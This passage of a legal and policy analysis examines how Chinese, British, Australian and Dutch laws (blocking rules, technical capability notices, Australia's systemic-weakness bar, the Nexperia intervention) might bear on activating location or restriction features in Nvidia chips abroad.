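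China has already used similar powers. On May 2, 2026, its commerce ministry ordered Chinese citizens and companies not to recognize or comply with American sanctions on five refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the order relied partly on blocking rules from January 2021, which concern foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The 2021 rules would fit an order that cut off a Chinese tenant from chips in Malaysia. They would fit an order to disable a chip in Shenzhen less well, but Decree 835 isn't limited to trade with third countries.

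China's Data Security Law is another obstacle to reporting features. It forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval from Chinese authorities. A Chinese company that knowingly let its chips report to a server run on BIS's behalf could break that law, even if it had bought the chips legally under an American licence.

### Britain's technical capability notices

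Other governments could try to issue their own activation orders. In Britain, one apparent option is a technical capability notice, which the Home Secretary can give a company under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The notice requires the company to be able to help with surveillance warrants or demands for communications data. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve it. A notice can go to a company outside the United Kingdom and require it to act abroad.

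#### The dispute with Apple

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even for police with a warrant. Britain gave Apple a notice requiring it to keep the ability to read such data, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a later court filing, the notice sought access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

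Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that month because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), and the campaign group Liberty (2026).

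On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. It hasn't decided whether the notice was lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A government spokesperson said the notice only required Apple to maintain help it had given the police for years.

The Apple dispute is awkward for any American plan to alter chips abroad. Gabbard objected that a foreign government's order to a technology company would affect Americans' private data, and a Malaysian minister could object in nearly the same words if BIS ordered Nvidia to alter chips in Malaysia. Nvidia also couldn't limit the damage as Apple could, by withdrawing a feature from one country, because customers already own the chips.

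#### Whether Nvidia is a telecommunications operator

A notice can go only to a postal or telecommunications operator, or to a company that plans to become one. Selling chips doesn't put Nvidia in either group. But the Act defines telecommunications very broadly. An operator includes anyone who controls a system that is partly in the United Kingdom and transmits communications, including signals between machines. Fleet Intelligence sends data from customers' servers to Nvidia's cloud, so Nvidia might count as an operator of that service. The definition would have to be stretched considerably to cover the firmware of a chip whose owner had never enrolled it in the service. The government could much more easily give a notice to a British cloud company that rents out chips.

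A notice must also serve to prepare the company to help with warrants or with demands for communications data. One kind of British warrant lets officials interfere with a device to obtain information, so a notice might require Nvidia to be ready to locate a particular smuggled chip. The Act is therefore a possible but awkward basis for a reporting feature, and a poor one for a restricting feature, because stopping a chip obtains no information.

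### Australia's bar on systemic weaknesses

Australia's law covers chip designers much more clearly. Parliament passed it in 2018 to help police and intelligence agencies deal with encryption. The companies that can receive a notice include corporations that manufacture or supply "data processing devices" for use in Australia, and those that develop or update software for computers likely to connect to an Australian network (Australian Government, 2025). Foreign corporations qualify, so Nvidia almost certainly falls within the statute.

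Australia's Attorney-General can, with another minister's approval, issue a notice requiring such a company to install software or help modify a technology. The notice must help an intelligence or law enforcement agency to protect national security or to investigate crimes, including foreign crimes, that carry at least three years in prison. Wilful violations of American export law carry up to 20 years, so Australia could in principle order Nvidia to help find chips in Australia for an American smuggling investigation.

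The Australian law also settles some practical questions that the main American statutes leave open:

- The company normally gets at least 28 days to respond to a proposed notice.
- It can ask for a review by a technical expert and a retired judge.
- The government normally pays its reasonable costs.
- It is protected from civil lawsuits in Australia if it complies.
- A notice lasts no more than 12 months unless the company agrees to extend it.

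A notice can't replace a warrant. If police would need a warrant to track a chip, they must still get one, and the notice can then make Nvidia help them carry it out. The law is weak support for activating features that restrict a chip's use, because a notice only helps an agency use powers it already has. The agency would need another law that let it stop the chip.

The law's best-known limit is that a notice cannot require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into electronic protection, such as encryption or authentication. A weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology. Officials may still seek a weakness in devices connected with a particular person, as long as it doesn't endanger the security of other people's information.

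For chips, this prohibition would block less than its name suggests. A location check that uses a chip's existing key to sign a reply doesn't weaken the chip's encryption or authentication, even if Nvidia adds the check to every H100 in Australia. An order to let unsigned firmware past Secure Boot would violate the prohibition, because any attacker could use the same opening. A badly designed shutdown feature might violate it too, though one that accepts only properly signed certificates arguably wouldn't.

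In Britain a judge must approve each notice, whereas in Australia two ministers can agree to issue one. An official review in 2020 recommended giving that decision to a judicial authority, according to iTnews' *Australia's anti-encryption laws need judicial oversight*. The March 2025 text of the Australian law still left it with the Attorney-General.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used emergency powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies buy in huge numbers. The powers came from the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reports that Karremans acted because Nexperia's chief executive had allegedly tried to transfer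 technology and other assets to a foreign company.

The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production could continue. Nexperia needed his approval to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions, according to Saha's *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia* (2025). The order could last at most a year. The chief executive's suspension came from a separate case, in which an Amsterdam court found good reason to doubt how the company was being run.

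China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers feared serious shortages. On November 19, after talks with Chinese officials, Karremans suspended the order, which had lasted 50 days, but the chief executive remained suspended. Karremans called the order's suspension a constructive step and welcomed the measures China had taken to restore supplies. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, suggests that pressure from carmakers may have influenced his decision.

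A Dutch minister could therefore take emergency control of a chip company's decisions, but the order didn't cover chips in cars that customers had already bought. The Act would also be a strange basis for ordering Nvidia to activate a feature, because Nvidia isn't a Dutch company and the Act is meant to keep goods available. A location check does little to keep chips available, and a feature that stops them from working would make them less available.
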